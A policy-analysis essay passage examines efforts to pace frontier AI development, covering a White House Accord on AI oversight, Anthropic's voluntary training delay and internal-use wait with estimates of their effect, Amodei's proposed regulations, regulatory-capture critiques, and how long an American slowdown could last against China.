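Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support within hours of the call to slow frontier AI. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed, and the US government called the idea a hoax. The support is weak evidence that the companies are willing to slow down, since it didn't commit them to anything.

### The White House Accord

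On September 29, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three.

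The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also leaves companies free to race, because a company can pass every audit of its controls while developing AI as fast as it can.

Audits could still help companies restrain one another if they showed each company what its rivals were doing. But under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the audited company's own board. Unless companies share the findings, the audits do not let them see each other's progress, which pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

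The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The Accord mentions possible future laws but proposes none.

### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei's second essay added limits on Anthropic's own work. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft, and that no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

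After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. Its safety and security teams can use the model immediately. Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

A third measure pauses the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. This limits what customers can do with the models, but it does not slow research inside the company. Rivals also have to wait longer to see new models, which makes the embedded evaluators' reports more important.

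Parekh adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Unlike the release pause, these moves directly take people away from capability research.

Some readers doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement to hide that it was racing, an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's earlier training schedule to settle the question.

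### Why six weeks of delay buys two or three days

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI development to estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group uses the model to estimate how much a given company or government policy would delay certain AI milestones. The results vary widely with the assumptions, so the group reports medians. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

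The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they have learned since November. The main loss is the help the new model would have given researchers if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

A much simpler calculation than the group's own shows how this works. Suppose a new model makes research m times as fast but arrives w days late. During the delay, researchers do w days of work at the old speed, which would have taken only w/m days with the new model. The delay therefore sets research back by

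w · (1 − 1/m) days.

If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 42-day delay would set research back by 21 days. A setback of 2.5 days implies that the model would speed up research by only about 6 percent. This may be realistic if Anthropic can keep improving its existing models, but a larger jump in ability would make the delay more valuable.

A shorter wait can achieve more if the company repeats it for every model. By the same formula, a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days each time a new model doubles the speed of research. Two doublings would therefore add up to a two-week delay, and four to a four-week delay. Lifland's projections for a 14-day wait throughout takeoff happen to be similar, with a delay of about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four for the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

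Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since Anthropic's next product could arrive six weeks late even if its research lost only a few days. But if its research loses so little, the delay also helps rivals less than a six-week delay in research would.

### Acting before rivals

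Amodei's main reason for moving first is again the "race to the top", the hope that rivals will copy careful practices. He writes that the phrase does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can copy published safety methods, and detailed risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. Anthropic also intends the voluntary steps to show that it believes in the rules it wants for everyone.

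Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company also draws others into the race toward superintelligence. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, persuading others to match them does little to make up for a faster race. Amodei concedes that a company can exert some of the same pressure without being in the lead.

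So far, there is more evidence that rivals have copied Anthropic's openness than its restraint. OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors two months after Amodei promised to admit evaluators. Anthropic's example may have contributed, but the Accord and OpenAI's own security incidents may have too.

On the day of the Accord, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more capable and independent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. The delay might relieve some commercial pressure, but it does not limit research.

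One commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes safety problems slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn. If so, OpenAI was reacting to its own problems, not to Anthropic's restraint. Amodei announced the training delay only on November 30, so rivals have had little time to respond.

### What the law would impose on everyone

Amodei proposes five requirements for companies at or near the frontier.

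| Requirement | What it involves | Direct limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Assess every new frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | No |
| Testing and audits | Submit models to government or licensed testers; the government may block dangerous training or use | Only if it blocks a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access of employees | No |
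| Waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | Halt training or use beyond set levels unless safety and security have improved to match | Yes |

The waiting period would delay every American company equally, so none would fall behind another by observing it. An agency could extend it substantially. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

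The last requirement resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that somebody has to decide where the safety threshold is. Lifland expects such decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would still rather have the government make them than leave them to the companies. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials could measure without judging how dangerous a model is.

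Critics of both the letter and the second essay have called such proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Axios reported in December that Sacks had made this charge against the November plan. A rich company can bear evaluators, audits and long waits more easily than a newcomer can. The exemption for companies far from the frontier protects small firms only until they start to catch up.

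A company's support for a common rule doesn't show whether its motive is safety or profit, because it would gain from the rule either way. The details of the proposal are more informative. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite.

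Anthropic's voluntary steps are weaker evidence, since they may cost it little. Parekh notes that the company's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. A rule that benefits incumbents may still reduce danger. In the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, fewer competitors lower the risk of disaster, although customers might be worse off in other ways.

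### How much time the lead over China allows

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, but argues that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice that lead. He wants to combine the slowdown with tighter export controls on AI chips, and supports three bills for this purpose. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears losing to authoritarian states.

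The AI Futures Project agrees that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have outputs from less capable American models to train on and less advanced methods to steal. But Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. Lifland thinks Amodei believes domestic measures would be enough, although Amodei does not say so explicitly.

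The disagreement is therefore about how much time safety research needs and how much China would slow down. The next table shows how much Chinese progress would have to slow for an American pause to last a given time before China caught up.

| Length of pause | With a 12-month lead | With a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | no slowdown needed | 50% slower |
| 2 years | 50% slower | 75% slower |
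| 5 years | 80% slower | 90% slower |

Amodei's partial slowdown is less demanding. Suppose that, at full speed, American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese companies in 36. If the Americans halved their speed and Chinese progress slowed by a quarter, both would arrive after 48 months. The world would gain two years, but the Americans would lose their lead. That might satisfy Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two, but not the AI Futures Project.

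Lifland favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it, and the United States would try to slow China by other means.

Political support for such a deal is uncertain. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal in early October, shortly after the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. In November, Trump said he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

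Pausing before an agreement also puts the lead at risk. If China continued at full speed during six months of failed negotiations, the United States would lose half of a 12-month lead, or all of a 6-month one.
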